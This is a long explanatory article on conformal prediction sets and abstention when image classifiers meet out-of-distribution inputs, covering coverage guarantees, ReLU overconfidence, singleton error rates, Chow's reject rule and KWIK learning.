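# Abstention and larger prediction sets when a classifier meets out-of-distribution inputs

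## Prediction sets, coverage and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers return a single label. A set-valued classifier returns a prediction set, which may contain any number of the labels, including all or none. Prediction sets are most obviously useful for ambiguous inputs. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Set-valued classification*, put the error rate of single-label classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at around 20% for the models of the time. They attributed much of that error to the photographs themselves. Some show several objects, and in others something hides the object or the picture is so noisy that even a human expert could not be sure of the class. A short list of candidate labels would avoid errors caused by having to choose one label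 for such pictures.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different distribution than the training data, are a harder problem. On such an input, a set-valued classifier can return no labels, many labels, or one or two wrong labels, and these results have quite different consequences for whoever acts on them.

Suppose a classifier sorts animal photographs into six classes: dog, fox, cat, rabbit, horse and squirrel. Someone gives it a badly blurred photograph of a dog, then a sharp photograph of a penguin, then a square of randomly coloured pixels.

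A good answer for the blurred dog contains "dog". It may well also contain "fox" and "cat" if the blur has removed the details that distinguish these animals, and a user can fairly read the extra labels as a sign of doubt. Every label on the list would be false for the penguin, so the best available answer is the empty set, which the user reads as "none of the known classes fits". Returning the empty set is called abstention. It is also the right response to the square of random pixels, which shows no animal. If the classifier returned only "rabbit" for the penguin, that would be a small wrong set, meaning one or a few labels, none of them true.

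A prediction set lists candidates for one true class. Listing everything a picture contains is a different task, called multi-label classification. A set-valued classifier is also not quite the same as the older classifier with a reject option, which either names one class or declines to answer. Chzhen and colleagues point out that a set-valued classifier can decline in two ways, by returning the empty set or by returning more than one label.

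### From probabilities to a set

A neural network that classifies images usually ends in a softmax step, which turns the network's raw outputs into a number between 0 and 1 for each class, with the numbers adding up to 1. An image might get 0.97 for "dog" and 0.01 for "fox". Training does not ensure that these numbers are accurate probabilities, though people read them that way. Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, treat them as a heuristic that may be badly overfitted, and use fresh data to correct for that.

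A prediction set of fixed size, such as the five most probable labels used in the official ImageNet challenge, is larger than necessary for an easy photograph and may be too small for a hard one. A threshold on the probability lets the size of the set vary with the input, but the threshold has to be chosen.

Coverage is the share of inputs whose prediction set contains the true label. The user picks a miscoverage level, α, which is the share of inputs for which they will tolerate a set that misses the true label. The target coverage is 1 − α, so α = 0.1 gives a target of 90%.

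Split conformal prediction finds the threshold that meets the target. The general method, conformal prediction, grew out of work by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) date the method's earliest form to a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik, and the split version to Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues in 2002. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer wrote the first book on the subject in 2005.

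The procedure needs a trained classifier and some labelled photographs that were not used in training. Suppose there are 99 of these calibration photographs, and α = 0.1.

1. Run each calibration photograph through the classifier and look up the probability of its true label. One minus that probability is the nonconformity score, a number for how badly a label fits an input. A dog photograph with 0.97 on "dog" scores 0.03. One with only 0.25 on "dog" scores 0.75.
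2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th. (For n calibration examples the rule is to take the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and 0.9 × 100 is 90.) Say that this score is 0.8. It is the threshold.
3. For a new photograph, whose true label nobody knows, work out the score that each of the six labels would have if it were the true one. Keep the labels that score 0.8 or less.

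A score of at most 0.8 means a probability of at least 0.2, so the prediction set contains every label with probability 0.2 or more. The following examples apply this rule to three photographs.

| Dog | Fox | Cat | Rabbit | Horse | Squirrel | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 | dog, fox, cat, rabbit |
| 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | dog |
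| 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | empty |

The top row gives a set of four labels, which narrowly includes "rabbit". The middle row gives a singleton, a set with exactly one label. The bottom row gives an empty set because one sixth, about 0.17, is below the 0.2 threshold.

In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved that if the probabilities are the true ones, keeping every label whose probability is above a single threshold gives the smallest average set of any method with the same coverage. They also noted that this rule can return an empty set, and that one practical cause is a point that fits none of the existing classes.

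### What the 90% means

The prediction set for a new photograph is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α, here 90%. This guarantee holds for any classifier and any number of calibration photographs. It requires only that the calibration photographs and the new one be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to appear in any order. Drawing them all independently from one source, or picking them all at random from one collection, satisfies this condition.

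The new photograph's true label has a score, although nobody can see it, and adding it to the 99 calibration scores makes 100. If every order of the photographs is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set includes the true label exactly when the new score is among the 90 lowest, so the chance of inclusion is 90%, leaving aside ties between scores, which can only raise coverage. This is also why the method uses the 90th lowest of the 99 calibration scores. Nine tenths of 99 is 89.1, and rounding down to the 89th score would give 89% coverage, just under the target.

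The coverage argument doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier, but a bad classifier produces larger and less useful sets. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case where the scores are random noise. The sets are then random selections of labels, just large enough to include the true label at the required rate. A coverage figure is therefore not very informative without the average number of labels per set.

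The 90% is also an average in two senses. First, it is an average over possible calibration sets. A particular batch of 99 photographs may be a little easy or a little hard, which makes the threshold a little low or high. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent draws without ties, long-run coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. An unlucky batch could easily result in 87% coverage even when the user follows the procedure correctly. More data narrows the spread, and with 1,000 calibration examples coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

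Split conformal prediction promises coverage on average over inputs, which is called marginal coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. The prediction sets always contain the right answer for group A and never for group B. Overall coverage is 90%, as promised, but the sets are useless to anyone in group B. Split conformal prediction does not provide conditional coverage, the stronger property that coverage is at least 90% for each possible input.

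In the imaginary case, group A could be sharp photographs and group B unfamiliar, blurred ones. A milder version happens in practice. One experiment in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) used a mixture of 90% ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and 10% artificially corrupted ones. Standard conformal prediction reached its 90% coverage target over the whole mixture but fell short on the unreliable images, meaning those whose 50 nearest neighbours the existing model had often misclassified.

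The 90% figure describes how often the procedure's prediction sets contain the true label over many photographs, so the singleton "dog" in the table does not mean that this photograph has a 90% chance of showing a dog. A procedure can guarantee 90% coverage for each photograph separately by ignoring the picture and, at random, returning all six labels nine times in ten and an empty set otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this rule to show how uninformative such a guarantee can be. When inputs vary continuously, no method that keeps the guarantee for every distribution can be more informative than this rule.

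### Inputs with a right label and inputs without one

The blurred dog and the penguin are both out-of-distribution, but a prediction set can cover the true label only for the dog. The dog is a shifted input because its true label is still one of the six. The penguin is a novel-class input because its true class is not on the list. The random pixels belong with the penguin, since none of the six labels is right for them either.

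Researchers who work on detecting OOD inputs make much the same distinction under other names. They call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the classes do not, and semantic shift when new classes appear. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes the first as "label-preserving" and the second as "label-altering". The formal definition of covariate shift, as in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), is slightly stricter than the everyday one. It requires that only the mix of inputs changes, while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. The everyday definition requires only that a shifted input's true label is one of the classifier's classes.

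Coverage is still a good measure for shifted inputs. One can collect a thousand blurred photographs of the six animals, build the sets and count how many contain the true label. But the reason to expect 90% coverage no longer holds. If all 99 calibration photographs were sharp and the new one is blurred, the order is no longer random, because the blurred one always comes last. Blur tends to lower the probability of the true label, which raises its score. Only nine of the 99 sharp photographs scored above the threshold of 0.8, but far more than one in ten of the blurred ones may do so. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which calibration includes both kinds of photograph but has a larger share of easy ones than there will be in use. The threshold is then too low for the later photographs.

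Papers disagree about whether a classifier should answer at all on shifted inputs. *COOkeD* (2025) holds that it should, and therefore counts shifted photographs of known classes as in-distribution. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, likewise treats covariate shift mostly as a test of how well a model generalises, and applies the requirement that a model "should not make any prediction" only to new classes. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) disagrees, because shifts range from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, and in the worst cases it is sensible to discard the prediction as unreliable. This objection seems right for the blurred dog. With a little blur, the user should expect a set containing "dog". If the picture is so blurred that no person could tell a dog from a horse, a true label still exists,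 but a set containing only "dog" would be right by luck, and it would be more honest to return all six labels or none.

Novel classes pose a different problem, which better calibration data will not fix, because a prediction set built from six labels cannot contain a seventh, such as "penguin". Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that new classes can appear even when exchangeability holds. If there are very many classes, some of them rare, the next example may belong to one that nobody has yet recorded, even though the source of the examples has not changed. If the next label is new with probability p, coverage of the ordinary method can drop as low as 1 − α − p and can never exceed 1 − p. With α = 0.1 and new labels on 5% of photographs, coverage may still reach the 90% target or may fall to 85%. With new labels on 20%,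 it lies between 70% and 80%, so the target cannot be met. The paper proposes adding a "joker" to the list of labels to stand for every class not yet seen, so that a set can be correct for a penguin.

Xie and colleagues distinguish their case from one where unfamiliar inputs come from a different source, as the random pixels do. The ceiling of 1 − p applies there too, because an ordinary set always misses a label that is not on the list. For the penguin alone, coverage is zero whether the classifier returns the empty set, all six labels, only "rabbit" or any other set, so coverage can't be used to distinguish a refusal from a confident error.

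## How a classifier produces a small, confident and wrong set

A small wrong set contains at least one label but no more than a few, and the true class is not among them. What counts as "a few" depends on the number of labels available. One or two would be few for the six animals, and perhaps five for a list of a thousand. In a two-class problem, only a set with one label can qualify, because a set with both excludes neither class. The classifier produces a small wrong set if it returns only "cat" for the blurred dog or only "rabbit" for the penguin. If it returns all six labels for the penguin, the set is still wrong but it isn't small, and it gives the user no reason to prefer one animal to another.

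Such a set is confident in the sense that it excludes nearly every alternative, though the classifier may give the labels in it quite a low probability. With the 0.2 cutoff from the animal example, if the classifier assigns a photograph 0.25 for "rabbit" and 0.15 for each of the other five labels, the set contains only "rabbit". Someone who sees only the set can't tell whether the probability of "rabbit" was 0.25 or 0.97.

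Small wrong sets have four main causes, and several of them can act on the same input.

### Probabilities that leave out how unusual the input is

The softmax numbers are estimates of p(y|x), the probability of class y given the input x. By Bayes' rule,

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x).

Here p(x|y) measures how likely class y is to produce an input like x, p(y) is how common the class is, and p(x) is how common such inputs are over all the known classes combined. Dividing by p(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1, but it also cancels out the rarity of the input. If x becomes a million times less likely under every class, the top and bottom of the fraction both shrink by a factor of a million, and p(y|x) does not change.

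Take two equally common classes whose inputs are single numbers. Class A follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and class B follows N(3,1). Now suppose the input is x = 20. It lies 20 standard deviations from the mean of A and 17 from the mean of B, so in practice neither class would ever produce it. Its density under B is about 7 × 10⁻⁶⁴. Under A it is smaller still, about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸⁸, and only the ratio of the two matters. The log odds for B (the natural logarithm of that ratio) are

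(20² − 17²) / 2 = (400 − 289) / 2 = 55.5,

which leaves A with a probability of less than 10⁻²⁴. Any ordinary threshold then gives the singleton B.

The log odds of B are 3x − 4.5, so the probability of B keeps rising as x increases. It is about 98.9% for an input at 3, the centre of class B, and even higher for the absurd input at 20.

There is no estimation error in this example. The probabilities are exact, but they answer a narrower question than the user probably has in mind, namely which class is likelier *given that* the input came from A or B. Suppose that one input in a million comes from some third source, which spreads its inputs evenly between −50 and 50. At x = 20 that source is a likelier origin than B by a factor of more than 10⁵⁵. The log odds of 55.5 showed only that A was an even worse explanation than B. (A score based on p(x|y) keeps the information about rarity, and some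 abstaining methods use one for that reason.)

Guan and Tibshirani (2019) give a two-dimensional example in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*. They trained a logistic regression model, a simple classifier that outputs probabilities, on two classes, and its error rate on held-out training data was extremely low. They then gave it test points from a very different distribution. The model assigned most of them to class 1 with high probability, although the points lay far from the training data and were most likely outliers. The held-out error rate did not reveal this problem because held-out data come from the same source as the training data.

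A neural network with a softmax output has the same limitation. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, notes that a network trained to classify cats and dogs will return some value even for a picture of a pizza. Softmax divides a total of 1 between "cat" and "dog", whatever the picture shows.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

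In the two-class example, the exact probabilities became more extreme with distance. Many neural networks' probabilities also do this because of how the networks are built, regardless of what the exact probabilities would be. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the network's raw outputs, called logits, are linear functions of the input plus a constant.

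The proof multiplies the input x by a growing number α, so that αx moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left. There are finitely many regions, so the line eventually stays in one of them. There, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The class whose logit grows fastest eventually leads the others by an ever larger margin, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

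For almost every input x and any ε > 0, there is a factor α and a class k such that the network gives class k a probability of at least 1 − ε at αx. The theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. It requires that no two classes have logits with identical slopes in the same region, and Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. It also requires that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values are bounded.

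Far enough from the training data, the nonconformity score of the favoured label falls towards 0 and the scores of all the others rise towards 1, so any threshold strictly between 0 and 1 gives a prediction set containing only the favoured label. Hein and colleagues pointed out that temperature scaling, a common correction that divides every logit by the same constant, cannot detect these inputs, because a margin that grows without limit still does so after the division. A reject option based on the classifier's confidence doesn't help either, since the confidence is high.

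They also measured the effect on four networks by multiplying images of random noise by larger and larger factors until the network gave some class a probability of 99.9%. Separately, they recorded the average top probability on unscaled ordinary images. In the table, MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, SVHN is a collection of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

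| Training data | Average top probability, familiar images | Same, smoothed noise | Same, unrelated image collections | Median scaling factor for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 49.2–82.1% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 73.8–80.0% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 53.1–59.2% | 9.9 |

Scaling by a factor of 8 usually pushes pixel values outside their valid range, but even when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into that range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still got a top probability above 95%. The effect is milder on the unscaled images, which matter more in practice. Their top probabilities were lower than those of familiar images but often still high enough to produce a small set. With a cutoff of 0.2, any image with a top probability above 0.8 gets a set with one label, because the remaining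 labels share less than 0.2.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images and on the variants of those images that produced the highest confidence. This greatly reduced overconfidence on images with valid pixel values, but the networks could still reach 99.9% confidence when inputs were scaled up enough.

Later work has partly extended the result. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, commonly use smooth units such as GELU instead of ReLU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce the function x², and the outputs of 14 grew without limit in both directions outside the training range. These networks predicted a number instead of a class, but a classifier's logits are also unbounded numbers, so they could grow in the same way. *Bayesian meta-learning for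 modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem of Hein and colleagues to inputs where only some features grow. This is more realistic for medical records, where time can run well past the training data while the other features stay in their usual range.

Layer normalisation, a step common in transformers that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size for each input, limits this result. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that the logits stay bounded after such a step, so the top probability cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales using statistics of the training data, does not provide this protection. Training on examples of unfamiliar data does not provide it either. In their illustration, such training lowered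 confidence just outside the training data, but confidence rose again further away.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved a related result for infinitely wide networks that predict numbers. A single layer normalisation keeps the expected output bounded everywhere, and without one, some training sets lead to arbitrarily large outputs. Even if a classifier's logits are bounded, it can still be confident and wrong, because a logit gap of 5 between two classes gives one of them a probability of 99.3%.

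Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency on realistic inputs with many dimensions. They tested image and text classifiers, among other models, on eight datasets. As inputs became less familiar, predictions moved towards a constant, close to the best answer one could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the share of each class in the training data. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs matching the network's weights poorly, which weakens activations in the later layers and lets the network's built-in constants dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors.

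Whether this constant leads to a cautious set depends on how common each class is in training. If the six animals are equally common, the constant assigns each one a probability of one sixth, and the 0.2 cutoff gives an empty set. But if 60% of the training photographs show dogs and each other animal makes up 8%, the constant gives the singleton "dog", so a prediction that seems cautious can still produce a small, wrong set.

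Rocha and colleagues attribute the two findings to different types of network. They argue that outputs diverge in networks with few input dimensions, unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and tend towards the constant in networks with many input dimensions, normalisation and a softmax output. They seem right about dimensions and normalisation but not about softmax. Softmax keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, but an overconfident network gives a probability close to 1, and Hein and colleagues proved their theorem for softmax probabilities.

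For ordinary photographs, overlap, where unfamiliar images produce much the same final-layer features as familiar ones, is probably a bigger problem than logits growing with distance. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 75% to 99%. This is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a lower confidence than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. Where confidence failed, overlap contributed more than extrapolation did. A penguin labelled "rabbit" is therefore more likely to share some features the network uses for rabbits than to lie far from the training data, where the logits are very large.

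### A threshold that does not react to the new input

Split conformal prediction corrects only for the overconfidence a classifier shows on the calibration data, and the threshold then stays fixed. A new input affects the outcome only through its scores, so two photographs with the same six probabilities get the same set, even if one shows a rabbit and the other a penguin. If the penguin gets 0.97 on "rabbit", its score is 0.03, which is well within the range of the calibration scores, and the procedure has no other information for detecting that the input is unusual.

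In the animal example, the set is empty only if all six probabilities are below 0.2. The largest of the six is always at least one sixth, or about 0.167, so the classifier can abstain only if its top probability falls between those two values, with the probabilities spread almost evenly over the six animals.

A stricter coverage target can make an empty set impossible. Suppose the user lowers α from 0.1 to 0.01 to be safer, and the cutoff drops from 0.2 to 0.1. Six probabilities that add up to 1 cannot all be below 0.1, so no photograph can now get an empty set, even though that is the best available answer for a penguin. If the classifier gives a penguin photograph a probability of 0.97 for "rabbit", the prediction set still contains only "rabbit".

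A very accurate classifier raises the cutoff. If the 90th of the 99 calibration scores is only 0.05, the cutoff is 0.95, and any photograph with no label at that level gets an empty set. Some unfamiliar inputs will then get empty sets, but so will some ambiguous photographs of real dogs and foxes. More calibration photographs would set the cutoff more precisely for familiar data, but they wouldn't change any of this.

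### Errors that gather in singletons

Small wrong sets also accumulate on familiar data, with every assumption of the method satisfied, because the coverage target counts sets of all sizes together. In a two-class problem, a set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong. All the other errors must be singletons. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use this to work out how often singletons are wrong. If the sets miss the true label on exactly a share α of inputs, then

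α = P(empty) + P(wrong | singleton) × P(singleton),

and therefore

P(wrong | singleton) = (α − P(empty)) / P(singleton).

With α = 0.05, no empty sets, and singletons for 40% of inputs, this gives an error rate among singletons of 0.05 / 0.40 = 12.5%. Out of 1,000 inputs, 600 get both labels, which always include the correct one, so all 50 permitted errors fall among the 400 singletons. Two-label sets don't narrow down the answer, so it is natural to act only on singletons. Someone who does so will be wrong one time in eight, even though the procedure has 95% coverage.

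A singleton share of 40% is plausible. In one of the paper's tests, a nearest-neighbour classifier on a dataset of 1,055 examples never gave singletons to more than about 40% of inputs, whatever the value of α. Empty sets lower the error rate among singletons, because each empty set counts as one of the permitted errors. If 2% of the sets in the example were empty, 7.5% of the singletons would be wrong. With more than two classes, the formula gives only an upper limit on this rate, because sets of two or three labels can also be wrong.

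The formula is exact for a version of conformal prediction that receives the true label after every prediction and breaks ties at random. With a single fixed calibration set, long-run coverage may be somewhat above or below the target. If an unlucky calibration set gives 93% coverage instead of 95%, the singleton error rate in the example rises from 12.5% to 17.5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues criticise earlier papers for using the formula with fixed calibration sets without this adjustment.

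The formula needs no true labels, so a user can estimate how many singletons are wrong by counting the empty sets and singletons in a batch. Unfamiliar inputs make this estimate unreliable. If 100 novel-class inputs are added to the 1,000 in the example and each gets a singleton, there are now 500 singletons, of which 150, or 30%, are wrong. The estimate falls to 0.05 × 1,100 / 500, or 11%, although the true error rate has more than doubled.

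### Fern and Dietterich's tests with unknown classes

Alan Fern and Tom Dietterich, computer scientists at Oregon State University, ran an early test of whether conformal prediction abstains when the true class is missing from the classifier's list of classes. Fern presented their slides, *Toward Explainable Uncertainty*, on 27 May 2016 at the *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute held in Berkeley with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

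They measured the size of a prediction set by its "ambiguity", the number of labels in the set minus one, divided by the total number of classes minus one. A set with one label scores 0, a set with every label scores 1, and an empty set scores slightly below 0. On familiar classes, average ambiguity was near the ideal value of 0 after a small amount of data, both for random forests (collections of decision trees that vote on the class) and for a neural network trained on CIFAR-10. The network abstained far less often than the forests.

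They then presented inputs from classes the models had never seen. For the random forests, they withheld one label from each training set and tested on examples of that class. The data included heart-rhythm records, recordings of fetal heart rate, and image segments. For the CIFAR-10 network, whose classes are animals and vehicles, they used sprites from the dungeon game Nethack, which are unrelated to any of the ten classes. The empty set was the only reasonable output in all these tests, but the models almost never abstained, except for a random forest tested on one of the two sets of heart data. The plot for that case is labeled "Abstains = Knows what it knows", and the plots for the others are labeled "Confident in single label".

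The ReLU theorem does not apply to the forests. A decision tree runs an input through a series of tests and ends with a vote for one of the known classes. Because no tree can vote for "none of these", normalisation and the fixed threshold are enough to produce small wrong sets, even when no logits grow without bound. Fern and Dietterich concluded that standard conformal prediction is not sufficient on its own when new classes can appear. They proposed training classifiers to abstain reliably or putting an anomaly detector in front of them. *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) later presented work on detecting new categories with guarantees.

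The slides show the results as plots and don't give abstention rates, the number of test inputs or the coverage target for the tests with unknown classes. They also don't explain why one random forest abstained when the other models did not. Average ambiguity is an imperfect measure of confidence, because equal numbers of empty sets and two-label sets average 0, just as a batch of singletons does.

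The Nethack result is particularly hard to interpret without the coverage target and the network's accuracy. The slides define a neural network's nonconformity score for a label as the largest output among the other labels divided by the output for that label. If the outputs are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the scores are about 0.19, 5.3 and 16. The top label can never score above 1, and the true label of a misclassified calibration image scores at least 1. At a 95% target, a network that misclassifies more than 5% of its calibration images will therefore always include its top label, so it can never abstain. The CIFAR-10 network that Hein and colleagues trained about two years later had an error rate of 8.87%. If Fern and Dietterich's network was no more accurate than that and the target was 95%, the choice of score made it impossible for the network to abstain on the Nethack sprites.

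## Why a small wrong set is judged worse than an empty or a large one

Since coverage is zero for the penguin whatever the classifier returns, any reason to prefer one answer to another has to come from what happens afterwards. The usual argument has three premises:

1. Whoever receives a prediction set acts on a small one, and checks the input if the set is empty or large.
2. Classifiers make more errors on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones.
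3. A fallback exists, such as a specialist or a second test, and it costs less than an undetected error.

A classifier should indicate uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs by returning an empty set or a large one. A small wrong set is worse than either because it leads someone to act on an error that nobody checks.

Designers of medical systems often assume that users will treat small and large sets this way. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) describes a program that returns a set for each of several findings, with "present" and "absent" as the possible labels. It calls single-label sets "actionable" and treats an empty set as a reason for clinical review. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a paper on lung cancer, recommends closer monitoring or further tests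 rather than changing treatment when a set is ambiguous.

Coverage does not justify acting on singletons, because the errors it permits can be concentrated in them. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) criticises several publications for using conformal prediction this way. In practice, singletons are often more accurate than other predictions, but this is because of the network's measure of uncertainty, not the conformal procedure.

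A classifier is always wrong when it assigns a known label to an input from a novel class, but it only tends to make more errors on shifted inputs. A slightly blurred photo of a dog, for example, may be as easy to classify as a sharp one.

### Chow's rule and the price of a referral

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a classifier that may decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits this work with a model that assigns one penalty to an error and another to a refusal. Under this model, the classifier should refuse when the expected penalty for answering is higher than the penalty for refusing.

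Suppose a wrong action carries a loss of 100, a referral to a specialist who is always right carries a loss of 5, and a correct action carries no loss. If the chance of error is p, acting has an average loss of 100p, which is less than 5 only when p is below 5%. In general, this threshold is the loss from a referral divided by the loss from an error.

Now suppose 1,000 photographs all receive singletons. Of these, 950 show familiar animals, and 2% of their labels are wrong. The other 50 show penguins, and all their labels are wrong. The total is 19 + 50 = 69 errors, or 6.9%, which is over the limit. The user can't tell which singletons belong to penguins, so the best option is to refer all 1,000 photographs. The error rate passes 5% once penguins make up just over 3% of the batch.

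If the classifier had returned empty or large sets for the penguins, the user could have referred those 50 and acted on the rest. The table gives the total cost of each policy for three referral prices.

| Policy | Referral costs 5 | Referral costs 60 | Referral costs 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on all 1,000 | 6,900 | 6,900 | 6,900 |
| Refer all 1,000 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Refer only the 50 penguins | 2,150 | 4,900 | 7,900 |

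Showing the user the classifier's doubt saves 2,850 when a referral costs 5, and 2,000 when it costs 60. At 120, the user does better by acting on every label, even though every penguin is labeled wrongly. For shifted inputs, where the label may be right, referrals stop being worthwhile at a lower price. If the classifier is wrong about 30% of blurred dogs, acting on its best guess costs 30 on average, which is less than a referral at 40.

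Sometimes no fallback exists. A vehicle that has to steer around an obstacle within a second cannot wait for a specialist, and doing nothing may be as harmful as choosing wrongly. Someone who must name the blurred animal immediately gains nothing from a list of all six and would be better off with the classifier's best guess. Research on rejection usually excludes such cases. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2021) describes the standard framework as setting a lower penalty for rejection than for an error.

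The burden of a referral also depends on how many there are. Reviewers who can check 50 images a day may handle the first 50 with little disruption, but the next one delays another case. In the chest X-ray study, 23.5% of the sets contained both labels and 0.06% were empty. Its worked examples list ten findings per X-ray. If doubts about the ten findings arose independently, about 93% of X-rays would have at least one doubtful set, and a rule of checking every doubt would send all of those to a clinician. Doubts probably cluster in difficult images, which would reduce the number of referrals, but there could still be too many. A hospital with too many referrals should raise the referral penalty in its calculation until its staff can handle the number that remains. It would then check only the cases with the highest risk of error and accept some small wrong sets among the others.

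Giving every error the same penalty is also crude. A user who only wants to separate pets and wild animals from livestock may not mind if a blurred dog is called a fox, but would mind if it were called a horse. If a near miss has a penalty of 4 and a referral has a penalty of 5, the user should accept the near miss even when certain that the label is wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who looks at a skin image and thinks psoriasis is more likely than melanoma. Missing a melanoma is so harmful that the doctor may still do well to follow it up. A set containing only "psoriasis" could therefore be probably right and still lead to the worse decision.

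A more basic difficulty is that Chow's rule depends on the true chance of error. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Unfamiliar inputs can make these estimates much less accurate. If a classifier gives the penguin a probability of 0.97 for "rabbit", the expected loss from acting appears to be 3, so the classifier acts under the rule, even though the actual loss is 100.

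### Learning that "knows what it knows"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) formally requires a learner to admit when it cannot answer accurately. A "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learner receives one input at a time and must either give an accurate answer or return "I don't know". If it returns "I don't know", it then observes the correct answer, possibly with some noise. A single inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a chosen small number. The number of "I don't know" responses must also be limited, since otherwise the learner could succeed by never answering. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the guarantee does not require new inputs to resemble earlier ones.

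Their opening example is an agent that repeatedly crosses a network and wants the lowest-cost route. Each link has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The agent first takes the middle route, which costs 13. Ordinary regression then finds weights that fit every link travelled so far and predict a cost of 14 for both other routes. An agent that trusts this prediction never leaves the middle route, although the top route costs only 12. Two of the features always occurred together on the middle route, so their separate weights cannot be determined from the data, and one link on the top route has only one of these features. A KWIK learner identifies the cost of that link as unknown, so the agent tries the top route to learn it.

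For a finite list of hypotheses, the simplest method is to keep every hypothesis that agrees with the observations so far. Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular customer, the instigator, starts a fight whenever present unless another, the peacemaker, is also there. With ten customers, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. Each evening the learner checks what the remaining pairs predict, gives their answer if they all agree, and otherwise returns "I don't know". When they disagree, the outcome eliminates at least one pair, so the learner can return "I don't know" at most 89 times. Memorising the outcome for every possible group of customers could take 1,024 evenings.

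The collected predictions resemble a prediction set. One label means the answer is settled, and two mean it is in doubt. An empty set would mean that the observations had ruled out every hypothesis the learner started with, so the true one was not among them. Unlike a conformal singleton, a singleton here cannot be wrong under realizability, the strong assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the learner started with.

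Avoiding every error can also require very many abstentions. Li and colleagues give the example of learning which of n yes-or-no conditions must all hold for an outcome to occur. A learner that guesses "false" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) abstentions. For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million abstentions. If the penalty is 100 per mistake and 5 per abstention, the total is at most 4,100 for the first learner and about 5 million for the second.

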